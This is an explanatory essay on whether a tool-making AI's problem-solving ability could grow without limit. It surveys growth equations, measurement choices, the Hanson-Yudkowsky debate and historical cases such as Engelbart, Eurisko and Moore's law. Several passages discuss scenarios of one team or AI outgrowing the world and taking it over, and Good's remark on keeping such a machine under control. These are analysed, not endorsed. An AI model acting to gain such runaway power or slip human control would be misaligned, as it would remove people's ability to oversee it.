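# Would an AI that builds its own tools grow in problem-solving ability without limit?

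## What would it mean for a tool-maker's ability to grow without limit?

A tool-maker is a system that designs and builds tools and can use them to make further ones. People have been tool-makers since the Stone Age, and AI systems are starting to make tools too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, to design a faster way of multiplying matrices and to help write the code of new AI systems. If each tool helps to make a better one, would the system's ability to solve problems rise without limit?

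Suppose a company uses an AI to improve computer cooling. The AI writes a program that predicts how heat moves through a block of metal. It uses the program to design a machine that cuts finer cooling channels than any machine on the market can, and a workshop builds the machine from its drawings. Computers with the new parts run faster, and the AI runs on some of them, so it writes and tests its next program sooner. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) describes the same loop on a larger scale, in which software minds supply blueprints for better computers and machines, and those machines build better machines. I. J. Good had such a loop in mind in 1965 when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion".

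The heat program and the cutting machine are both tools. A tool is a program, instrument or machine that reduces the work needed to solve a recurring class of subproblems, so a calculation that the AI does once and throws away doesn't count. A specialised tool trades usefulness on other problems for better performance on a narrow class. The heat program, for example, can't help work out whether a bridge will stand. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is an extreme case. Hutter points out that it could do nothing except play chess.

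A system can perform better without becoming a better tool-maker. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives the example of computer memory. Buying more of it helps almost any system, but the system gets no better at improving itself unless it engineers a faster kind of memory. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the same distinction as an objection. He wrote that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people still improved by hand. Ord's list shows that AI has since done some of that work, so the example is dated, but the distinction still holds. If the company sold every new cooling part and left the AI on its old computers, the AI would have made a good tool but would be no faster at making the next.

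Problem-solving ability means what a system can solve with given time and resources, on a stated measure. For the cooling AI, the measure might be how many designs pass a fixed test each month on a fixed budget. If A is this number divided by its starting value, then A = 1 at the start and A = 2 means twice as many designs. The growth rate is the proportional gain per unit of time, so a gain of 0.1 in a year is 10% growth from A = 1 but 1% growth from A = 10.

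A can grow in four ways. It can approach a ceiling (a bounded level). It can pass every level while its growth rate stays below some fixed value (a bounded growth rate). Its growth rate can itself pass every fixed value while A stays finite on every date (an unbounded growth rate). Or A can pass every finite level before a definite date (a finite-time singularity). People who argue about growth "without limit" often have different cases in mind.

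### Shrinking gains, with and without a ceiling

Walsh illustrates how an AI could improve itself an infinite number of times and still end up with no more than double its original ability. Suppose A starts at 1, and the first new tool adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. A rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and is about 1.999 after ten tools. It gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never exceeds it.

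Ability can have a ceiling and still grow very high, because the ceiling depends on the size of the first gain. If ability starts at 1, the first tool adds g, and each later gain is half the one before, the gains add up to 2g and the ceiling is 1 + 2g. A first gain of 10 puts the ceiling at 21, and a first gain of a million puts it at about two million, which for most purposes nobody would call a limit.

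Halving gains are a case of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the last. Walsh thinks AI research has mostly looked like this, with easy improvements at the start and great difficulty afterwards. But diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a ceiling, as Yampolskiy argues in his reply to Walsh. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually passes any given level.

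The gains 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on add up to more than any limit, because we can group them into batches that each total more than 1/2. The first batch is 1/3 and 1/4, which are both at least 1/4. The second is the four gains from 1/5 to 1/8, which are all at least 1/8. The next eight gains form another batch, then the next sixteen, and so on without end.

This growth has no limit, but it becomes very slow. Ten such tools add about 2.9 to A, a thousand add about 7.5, and a million add about 14. To add 100, the AI would need roughly 10^43 tools. At one tool a month, even a million would take more than 83,000 years. Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, and his example shows that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling on ability, but it gives no reason to expect fast growth. Whether Walsh's series or Yampolskiy's applies depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which neither of them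 measures.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If ability, A, rises at a speed proportional to its current level, it grows exponentially. For example, if dA/dt = 0.1A, where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises in units per year, then A rises at 0.1 units a year when it is 1 and at 5 units a year when it is 50. Starting from 1, A reaches 2.7 after ten years, 148 after fifty and about 22,000 after a hundred. A has no upper bound, but its growth rate stays at 10% a year, so it always takes about seven years to double.

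Economists usually write the general case as dA/dt = kA^p, where the returns exponent p expresses how strongly present ability feeds into further gains. At p = 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, but A still has no ceiling. With p = 1/2, k = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, A is 2.25 after ten years and 36 after a hundred, while the growth rate drops from 10% to under 2%. Ord cautions against reading much into the missing ceiling. He attributes it to the simplicity of equations of this form, in which diminishing returns alone can never stop growth. Slightly more flexible equations easily produce plateaus.

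Ord's example of an unbounded growth rate is a system that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. If A starts at 1 and compounds monthly, it reaches 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × … × 2.2, or about 310, after a year. (Ord treats the growth rate as rising smoothly, which gives the formula e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and a larger figure of about 1,339.) In month 100 the system grows by 1,000%, and its growth rate eventually exceeds any given rate. But A is still finite in every month, however distant.

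Economists had described a mechanism for this outcome before Ord wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, while technology improves at a steady pace. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and the economy reinvests enough to enlarge its stock of machines by another 2%, so output grows at 4%. After about 35 years, each machine produces twice as much, so reinvesting the same share of output enlarges the stock by 4% a year and output grows at 6%. After another 35 years, output grows at 10%. The growth rate keeps rising forever, but output remains finite at every date.

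A singularity needs stronger feedback. Suppose dA/dt = 0.1A², so that doubling A quadruples the speed at which it rises. If A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), with t in years. A reaches 2 at year 5 and 10 at year 9. It passes 100 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year and 1,000 about four days before. At year 10 the formula divides by zero and A has no finite value. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many fit into ten years. The doubling times shrink in the same way as Walsh's halving gains.

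Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, and Ord's paper is largely about this distinction. Anyone who works only with the family dA/dt = kA^p will miss it, because every p above 1 leads to a singularity. One of Ord's counterexamples is dA/dt = A log A, which outgrows every exponential but has no singularity. He suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that such cases occupy a narrow zone among smooth equations. His main reason for expecting growth without a singularity is that each round of improvement takes time.

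Aghion and colleagues call a growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I" explosion and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" explosion. Trammell and Korinek keep those labels in their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and add two milder possibilities, a permanently higher growth rate and a lower one. The word "singularity" is used for several of these. Aghion and colleagues read the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II event and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as predicting only Type I. Walsh uses the word for exponential growth in machine intelligence, which he argues against. He therefore denies much more than Ord, who mainly doubts that growth could become infinite in finite time.

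Watching a tool-maker for a while may not show which path its ability, A, is on. The three example paths here all start at A = 1 and initially grow by about 10% a year. One levels off at 100 (dA/dt = 0.1A − 0.001A²), one grows exponentially (dA/dt = 0.1A), and one becomes infinite at year 100 (dA/dt = 0.1A^1.1).

| Year | Ceiling at 100 | Exponential | Singularity at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
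| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 60 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 99 | 8,103 | 10 billion |

After ten years the three are within about 7% of one another, and real measurements of AI ability are less precise than that. Ord concludes that, in general, returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against. That seems right, though the evidence is limited in either case. Economists try to estimate such exponents from how much research effort each new advance has needed.

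### How the choice of measure changes the answer

So far A has counted designs per month. Other measures of the same system can grow quite differently.

Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a chess program starts at 2,000 points and gains 40 a year, its rating grows linearly, and its growth rate starts at 2% and falls. But the same improvement multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.26 every year, which is exponential growth at 26%. Walsh has the same worry about intelligence in general, because exponential growth is only linear on a logarithmic scale.

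This change of scale preserves only some of the four outcomes. Ord's system with the rising monthly growth rate follows e^(0.05t²), and the logarithm of that is 0.05t², whose growth rate falls steadily. So whether a growth rate is bounded depends on the measure. The date of a singularity stays the same, because if A passes every level before year 10, its logarithm does too, though less steeply. A quantity with a ceiling also has a logarithm with a ceiling. Ord calls two measures "similar" when either one growing without bound implies that the other does, and choosing between similar measures doesn't affect whether there is a singularity.

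The problem is worse when two measures are not similar. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures, but they could also record the percentage of tasks it gets right. An AI that fails at one task in ten scores 90%, and one that fails at one in a thousand scores 99.9%. If the AI stops failing altogether, its time between failures becomes infinite, while its percentage reaches 100. This doesn't require anything impossible, because the infinity comes from the choice of measure. Ord calls this kind of infinity a "coordinate singularity", a term borrowed from physics.

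In a similar example from Hutter, perfect chess play has the value 1 and a program's ability I climbs steadily towards it. If ability is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity when the program becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible, because a program at 0.999 has almost nothing left to learn. But he adds that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide which of two rivals wins, so a bounded scale can hide differences that matter a great deal in practice.

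One current way to track AI is the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. Ord thinks it behaves much like time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, but a system could have that and still lack, for example, the ability to keep learning from experience.

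The share of test cases that one of the cooling AI's designs passes can never exceed 100%, however many tools the AI builds, but the number of passing designs it produces per month has no built-in cap. Anyone who claims that its ability will grow without limit has to say which measure they mean. Even the number of passing designs per month could rise sharply while the AI remained unable to do anything but produce these designs.

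### Why a singular model can be useful and still fail

The people who use models that predict infinite ability on a fixed date mostly don't believe that prediction. Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen; they expect the model to stop matching reality before that date. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably forbid a singularity in the strict sense, but that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would come close enough to deserve the name. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends its equations on similar grounds, arguing that a model can describe growth well over a limited interval even if it fails outside it.

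Exponential models also break down eventually, as when bacteria in a dish double on schedule until they run out of food, but a singular model has to fail sooner. Ord argues in defence of singular models that if ability levels off many orders of magnitude above where it began, a curve that fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of ability. That is fair, but it means we should give very little weight to the date of the singularity. Such a model can usefully predict a period of acceleration, but when that period ends depends on something outside the model.

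The best-known example is a curve that Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted in 1960 to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that this date marked the point where the equation stopped making physical sense, and that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' forecasts. But around 1993, population growth began to fall behind the curve, partly because people were having fewer children.

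## Has improving the tools that make tools ever set off runaway growth?

The argument that a good enough tool-maker would set off runaway growth predates most of these equations. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made it in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He argues that people would then never need to invent anything else, and the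 longer version on Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of this follows from the definition, but "unquestionably" doesn't. Good's premises could all hold while the gains shrank as in Walsh's halving series, and ability would then have a ceiling. Good also compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of engineers work together to design a modern computer, using a huge collection of tools. A machine could beat each of them individually and still add little to what they achieve as a group.

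People have used tools to improve tools for a very long time, so history offers at least a partial check.

### A company that keeps its best tools for itself

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a blog post called "Fund UberTool?". It began a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks an AI could improve itself extremely fast. Both sides appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for such a burst of self-improvement.

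Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can run in a circle. The cooling AI's heat program aids the cutting machine, the cutting machine aids computers, and computers aid the next heat program. Hanson regards such circles as a normal part of economic growth. Occasionally a set of tools has short circles and strong aid, and the whole set improves unusually quickly. He calls this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. These are presumably the three he mentions a few days later, when humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming.

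Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool Corp bringing a business plan to a venture capitalist. The firm has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it wants to spend millions on a rapid burst of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, or basically take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

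If the plan costs $10 million and success would be worth $10 trillion, the investment breaks even at odds of one in a million. But an investor has to believe several things to think the odds are even that good. Each round of improvement must lead to another about as large, or growth will die down. The firm must produce most of the improvements it needs, because it can't speed up work that happens elsewhere. Its rivals mustn't copy it or catch up during the years when it sells almost nothing. And tools that are good for making tools must also be good for making cars, medicines and whatever else the firm plans to sell.

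Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought one on the scale of farming would be too small. He would also distrust an UberTool whose founders talked about return on investment, since they wouldn't be acting as if they believed in their plan.

Whether a run of self-improvement lasts depends on what Yudkowsky calls k, roughly the size of each gain relative to the one before it. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A programmer can also run the compiler on itself. An ordinary compiler gains speed only once this way, because it finds the same improvements however fast it runs. Another kind might search for improvements until its time is up, so that a faster version would find more of them. If the first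 pass makes it 20% faster and k is 1/5, it is 24% faster than the original after two passes, 24.8% after three, and never more than 25%. If k were 1, each pass would add another 20 points indefinitely, and if k were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

### Engelbart's attempt

Douglas Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse, came closer to carrying out the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, Engelbart describes a way of life in which hunches and trial and error exist alongside powerful concepts, good notation and electronic aids, rather than a set of isolated tricks. His own team would live this way too, and use its tools to develop better ones.

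It's hard to think of a better candidate for runaway growth than Engelbart's team. As Hanson tells it, Engelbart saw before almost anyone else that computer tools would be especially good at improving one another, and he foresaw in detail what those tools would look like. He then led a skilled team for many years. The team built a working hypertext publishing system, and in 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, interactive text, video conferencing and email.

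Engelbart's work did not set off runaway growth. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, but his ideas still spread. Yudkowsky remarks that computer mice did come into use worldwide, but slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth.

Engelbart's project is an imperfect test of UberTool. He never planned to outgrow the rest of the world, and he publicly demonstrated inventions that UberTool would have kept secret. His team also lost its funding, possibly before its tools could start speeding up their own improvement. More tellingly, Hanson observes that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools, and the loss of funding doesn't obviously explain that. This is only an impression, though, because neither he nor Yudkowsky measured how fast the team worked with and without its tools.

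### The part that Engelbart couldn't improve

Yudkowsky thinks that Engelbart's loop was weak because it left the human brain as it was. He says things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with a typewriter. The real gain is then 2%. The rest of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a text editor doesn't improve. Likewise, a mouse helps an engineer write up an idea for a better mouse but doesn't help much with having the idea, so k is far below 1.

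Yudkowsky made up the percentages, and Hanson thought they were too low. He doubted that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and noted that some programmers still strongly prefer the old text editor Emacs.

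Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind. Many innovations let people change something they couldn't usefully change before, and each adds to the ways of improving everything else, yet the growth rate itself has very rarely changed. Yudkowsky answered that the mind comes earlier in the chain of causes. Evolution shaped the brain, brains came up with science, science established how much weight steel can carry, and engineers use that to build bridges. A change near the start of the chain affects everything after it. That is a good reason to think a better designer matters more than a better computer mouse, but not to think that designers are easy to improve or that a slightly better one will find the next improvement easier to make.

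Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, had already worked on its own methods by the time of this debate. It used rules of thumb to tackle design problems, such as putting together fleets for the war game *Traveller*. It became champion of the game without having played a human before. It also had rules for proposing new rules, and it could apply these to themselves. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Yudkowsky describes this as a more closed loop than any before it. Its progress still stalled, even with Lenat helping it prune its rules.

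Yudkowsky thinks Eurisko lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of the bad options. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation plausible. That explanation led Lenat to move on to Cyc, a vast hand-built collection of everyday knowledge. On either account, a system can redesign its own methods and still have a k below 1. That rules out the simplest version of Yudkowsky's reply, that Engelbart's only problem was that his loop didn't include the designer. The designer also has to be good at the job, and Eurisko was nowhere near human level.

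### Who supplies the improvements?

Hanson gives a different reason for Engelbart's failure. He doubts that even seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools, which a small team working in secret doesn't have.

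Yudkowsky largely accepts this for human teams and illustrates it with arithmetic. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by 0.5%. Or suppose the outside world has a thousand times as many brains as the firm. If the firm's tools make its people 50% more productive, which leads to a further 10% gain and then a further 1%, its output grows by a factor of about 1.67, but it needed a factor of a thousand. Engelbart also depended on chip-makers for his hardware and on a power company for his electricity, and better software couldn't make either of them work faster. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer couldn't use it to take over the world, because they wouldn't have the factories that make its chips.

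Secrecy is a problem for UberTool as well. Hanson thinks the gains from farming and industry were spread far more evenly than the gains from the origin of life, which seems to have left no trace of any competing form. He attributes the more even spread mainly to leaks of information, which let people copy whoever was ahead. UberTool needs both its lead and the thousands of small improvements that users suggest, but a firm that shares its tools to get those improvements will lose its lead.

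So the two agree that a human UberTool would fail, but they disagree about an AI that could do the outsiders' work itself. Yudkowsky says the outcome would be different if the tool were a mind that could automate more and more of the world's intellectual labour. Hanson asks why that should be any more believable than UberTool. He compares the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic in a passage from his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. A small team would have to discover a hugely powerful new design for AI, keep it secret, and then become better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined, all within days or months. Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that new designs were becoming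 rarer, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that a few geniuses don't account for most progress.

Some of these reasons have not held up well. A year later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made far more than a modest difference. But it needed enormous amounts of hardware to succeed, as Hanson would have expected, and other laboratories were soon using it too.

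All of this concerns whether one team could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson doesn't deny that the whole economy's growth could speed up. By his count, it may have done so three times, and after at least two of those speedups no single group came close to owning the results. Whether problem-solving ability can grow without limit doesn't depend on whether the tool-maker is one machine or the entire economy.

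### Chips that help to design chips

Computer chips are a good place to look for a strong loop, because engineers design them on computers. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes a 2010 piece by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to simulate and lay out their next chip, and a faster chip lets those computers run better simulations and take over more of the work. Naam regards such teams of people and software as superhuman intelligences that already improve themselves. Vinding adds that the software performs calculations no human could do, and that nearly every field of technology now relies on it. So machines far beyond human ability at some tasks have been helping to design their successors for years. Naam reports that Intel and Google kept growing, but that their percentage growth slowed as they got larger.

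Naam's figures for Google cover revenue, staff and servers, which are poor measures of problem-solving ability. A firm can run out of new customers while its products improve as fast as ever. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, is better evidence. Yudkowsky takes the doubling time to be about eighteen months. Each generation of chips gave engineers better computers, and the industry kept adding researchers, but the doubling time didn't shrink. In the terms used earlier, ability grew exponentially and the growth rate stayed bounded.

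Yudkowsky suggests a way to find out why progress didn't accelerate. Intel's engineers in 2008 would work on either computers from 1998 or computers from 2018, with the newer ones sealed so that the engineers got the speed without learning how they work. If faster computers were the main thing driving progress, the 2018 machines should cut the doubling time to something like 1.8 months. He guesses that they would cut it from eighteen months to seventeen, and that the 1998 machines would lengthen it to nineteen, but he invited anyone at Intel to correct him.

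He and Vinding can both be right. Engineers may be unable to design a modern chip by hand and still manage with ten-year-old computers. Growth depends on how much the next improvement in a tool helps, and further improvements to a tool that everyone relies on may help little.

Another possibility is that faster computers help engineers a lot, but each new generation of chips is harder to design. If the two effects cancel, the growth rate stays flat even though faster computers are helping engineers design the next ones. Yudkowsky's experiment would detect that help, but a graph of Moore's law wouldn't.

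Vinding expects the same of AI that writes better AI. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware production and energy supply would soon limit progress. In his view, whether intelligence can explode comes down to whether the economy can. He accepts that world economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent trends in economic and hardware growth make him sceptical that it will do so again.

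### Has civilisation progressed in a straight line?

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that people solve problems mostly with what they have built outside their heads, such as books, mathematics, computers and science. Civilisation has used these to build better ones for thousands of years, so he considered it already a self-improving system, and he didn't think better brains would make a qualitative difference to it. He claimed that its progress has been measurably linear. By his account, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. He blamed bottlenecks, diminishing returns, the effort of communicating and the growing time it takes to train a scientist.

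Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky counters that world GDP has grown roughly that way for a long time, which required people to find ways around one bottleneck after another. He is clearly right about this, but GDP growth has been mostly exponential, and steady exponential growth isn't an explosion.

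Their disagreement is partly about what to measure. If each discovery in physics raises output by the same percentage, then a constant number of discoveries per decade gives exponential growth in output, so Chollet could be right about the discoveries and Yudkowsky about the economy. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent times. He attributes this to bad institutions and the limits of human brains, which can't copy knowledge from one another, so every new scientist has to start from scratch. An AI could copy what it knew. Chollet's data can't show whether that would remove the problem, because it all comes from human scientists.

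Chollet also claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still wait for experiments to run on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If the researchers instead stayed the same and got computers a thousand times faster, he would expect progress to speed up by a factor of 5 at most. He has no data for either number, but they illustrate his view that history lacks the relevant case, because throughout recorded history people have sped up their tools without speeding up their own thinking.

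### When the designer runs on its own tools

Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers are software running on the chips they design. When the chips become twice as fast, the engineers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half. As in the earlier model with dA/dt = 0.1A², infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, in this case 36 months.

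Let y be the time the engineers have experienced and t the time on the calendar. If chip speed grows as e^y, and the engineers' experience runs at chip speed, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C is the date of the singularity. The same research process produces ordinary Moore's law when the engineers are human.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe chips would become infinitely fast, since physics limits what a chip can do, and he calls the scenario unrealistic. It assumes that factories, robots and customers speed up along with the engineers. Hanson objected that it also leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. The scenario still shows how much depends on whether the designers run on the chips they design. Yudkowsky expects that little would change if human engineers got chips six doublings ahead of their own. Engineers who ran on those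 chips would work 64 times faster and get through a ten-year stall in chip research in about eight weeks.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a group of minds that far outperforms any existing organisation, and a mind that thinks better than any human. Any one of them could eventually build the tools that yield the other two, so Bostrom says that all three have the same "indirect reach". On his account people have it too, if they are ever able to build one of the three. This makes the idea less useful than it sounds for predicting an explosion, because it concerns what a tool-maker can eventually reach, however long that takes, and people have been making tools since the Stone Age.

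We can't tell from past growth which of Yudkowsky's two versions of Intel an AI would resemble. As he points out, Moore's law fits equally well whether chips improve with each calendar year or with each year of engineers' thinking, because human engineers have always thought at the same speed. The evidence from Engelbart's team and Chollet's scientists is limited in the same way. Eurisko is the only case here in which the designer could change, but it was a very weak designer.

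The historical cases are strong evidence that a small team improving its tools in private wouldn't set off runaway growth while it still depends on everyone else for ideas, parts and power. They are much weaker evidence against runaway growth from an AI that does the designing itself, although people who expect this can't cite a precedent either. Yudkowsky's experiment with the sealed boxes would be better evidence than any of these cases. An AI company could run a version of it today by giving some of its research teams last year's model and others the newest one, then timing how long each team takes to make the next improvement.

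## Does a larger stock of tools make the next one easier or harder to invent?

Like Intel's engineers, any tool-maker can use its existing tools to help make the next one, but it has usually made the easiest tools already. Whether its ability grows faster or slower over time depends on which effect is stronger, and researchers have modeled both.

### New tools from old ones

Most inventions combine things that already exist. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives radio as an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other standard parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made it possible to build an oscillator, which generates pure waves, and the two led to a circuit that shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Engineers built radio transmitters and receivers from these circuits.

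A stock of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A hundred tools give 4,950 pairs and a thousand give 499,500, so ten times as many tools give about a hundred times as many pairs. If a fixed share of pairs can be combined into a useful new tool, a larger stock makes the next tool much easier to find.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this idea. He compares invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article about Weitzman's model and later ones, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs produce a good new idea. Testing all 4,950 pairs gives 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those gives about 60 more. Continuing this way, rounding down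 each time, gives the following numbers.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Growth during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 40% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 51% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 89% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 214% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 840% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 8,700% |

The growth rate dips at first, because the inventors have already tested the old pairs, and then it climbs very steeply.

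But all this testing costs money. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The US could then pay for 21 million tests a year by spending its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion. That covers the 1.6 million pairs in round 5, but not the 153 million in round 6. From then on, the number of new ideas depends on how many tests people can pay for, not on how many pairs there are. This is Weitzman's main result. He thinks the ultimate limit to growth is our ability to turn a huge supply of possible ideas into usable ones, rather than our ability to come up with them.

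The same limit applies to an AI that makes tools. If it can test 1,000 pairs a month and 1% of them work, it gets ten new tools a month, whether it already has 500 tools or 500,000. If each tool it owns speeds up testing enough for one more test a month, an AI with n tools gets 0.01n new ones a month, and its stock grows exponentially at 1% a month. To grow faster than exponentially, its testing capacity has to rise faster than its stock of tools. In Weitzman's model, the economy reinvests part of its income in research and usually settles into exponential growth. He also found that growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder, or become infinite if it gets easier.

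Much depends on whether the share of useful pairs stays at 1%. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones that drops this assumption. In Jones's model, progress depends on how good the best idea is, as when a light bulb replaces a candle. Suppose the quality of combinations follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Half of them are better than 0, about one in six is better than 1, and fewer than one in three million is better than 5. So as the best idea improves, a better one quickly becomes much harder to find.

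However, the number of combinations also rises extremely quickly, because n tools give about 2^n combinations of any size. If the quality of each combination is a draw from a bell curve, the best of N draws is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the best combination of n tools has a quality of about √(1.4n). That is about 12 for 100 tools and 24 for 400, so four times as many tools make the best combination twice as good. The growth in combinations therefore offsets the growth in difficulty, and if the stock of tools grows exponentially, quality does too, at half the rate.

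This works only if the inventor can search all the combinations for free, and 100 tools have about 10^30 of them. Jones assumes that people can somehow pick out the promising ones and spend money only on developing those. If they had to pay for every combination they looked at, progress would slow. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) model researchers whose ability to sort through combinations weakens as the number grows, and find that growth slows but never quite stops. They doubt that AI could solve this problem for good, since even 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

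That rules out an AI that checks every combination, but a good inventor doesn't do that, just as a good chess player doesn't check every possible game. The important question is how much better an AI could get at guessing which combinations will work. If its tools improved its guesses, it would in effect raise Weitzman's 1%, and we can't work out how far it could go by counting combinations.

### An experiment with circuits

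Arthur and Polak simulated invention by having a computer combine logic circuits, which take in 1s and 0s and put out 1s and 0s. The computer starts with only the NAND gate, which puts out 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise puts out 1. It also has a list of needs, such as adding two three-digit binary numbers or checking whether two numbers are equal. At each step, it picks up to 12 existing circuits, wires them together at random and compares the result with the list. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting some need than any earlier one, or does the same job more efficiently, the computer keeps it as a building block for later circuits.

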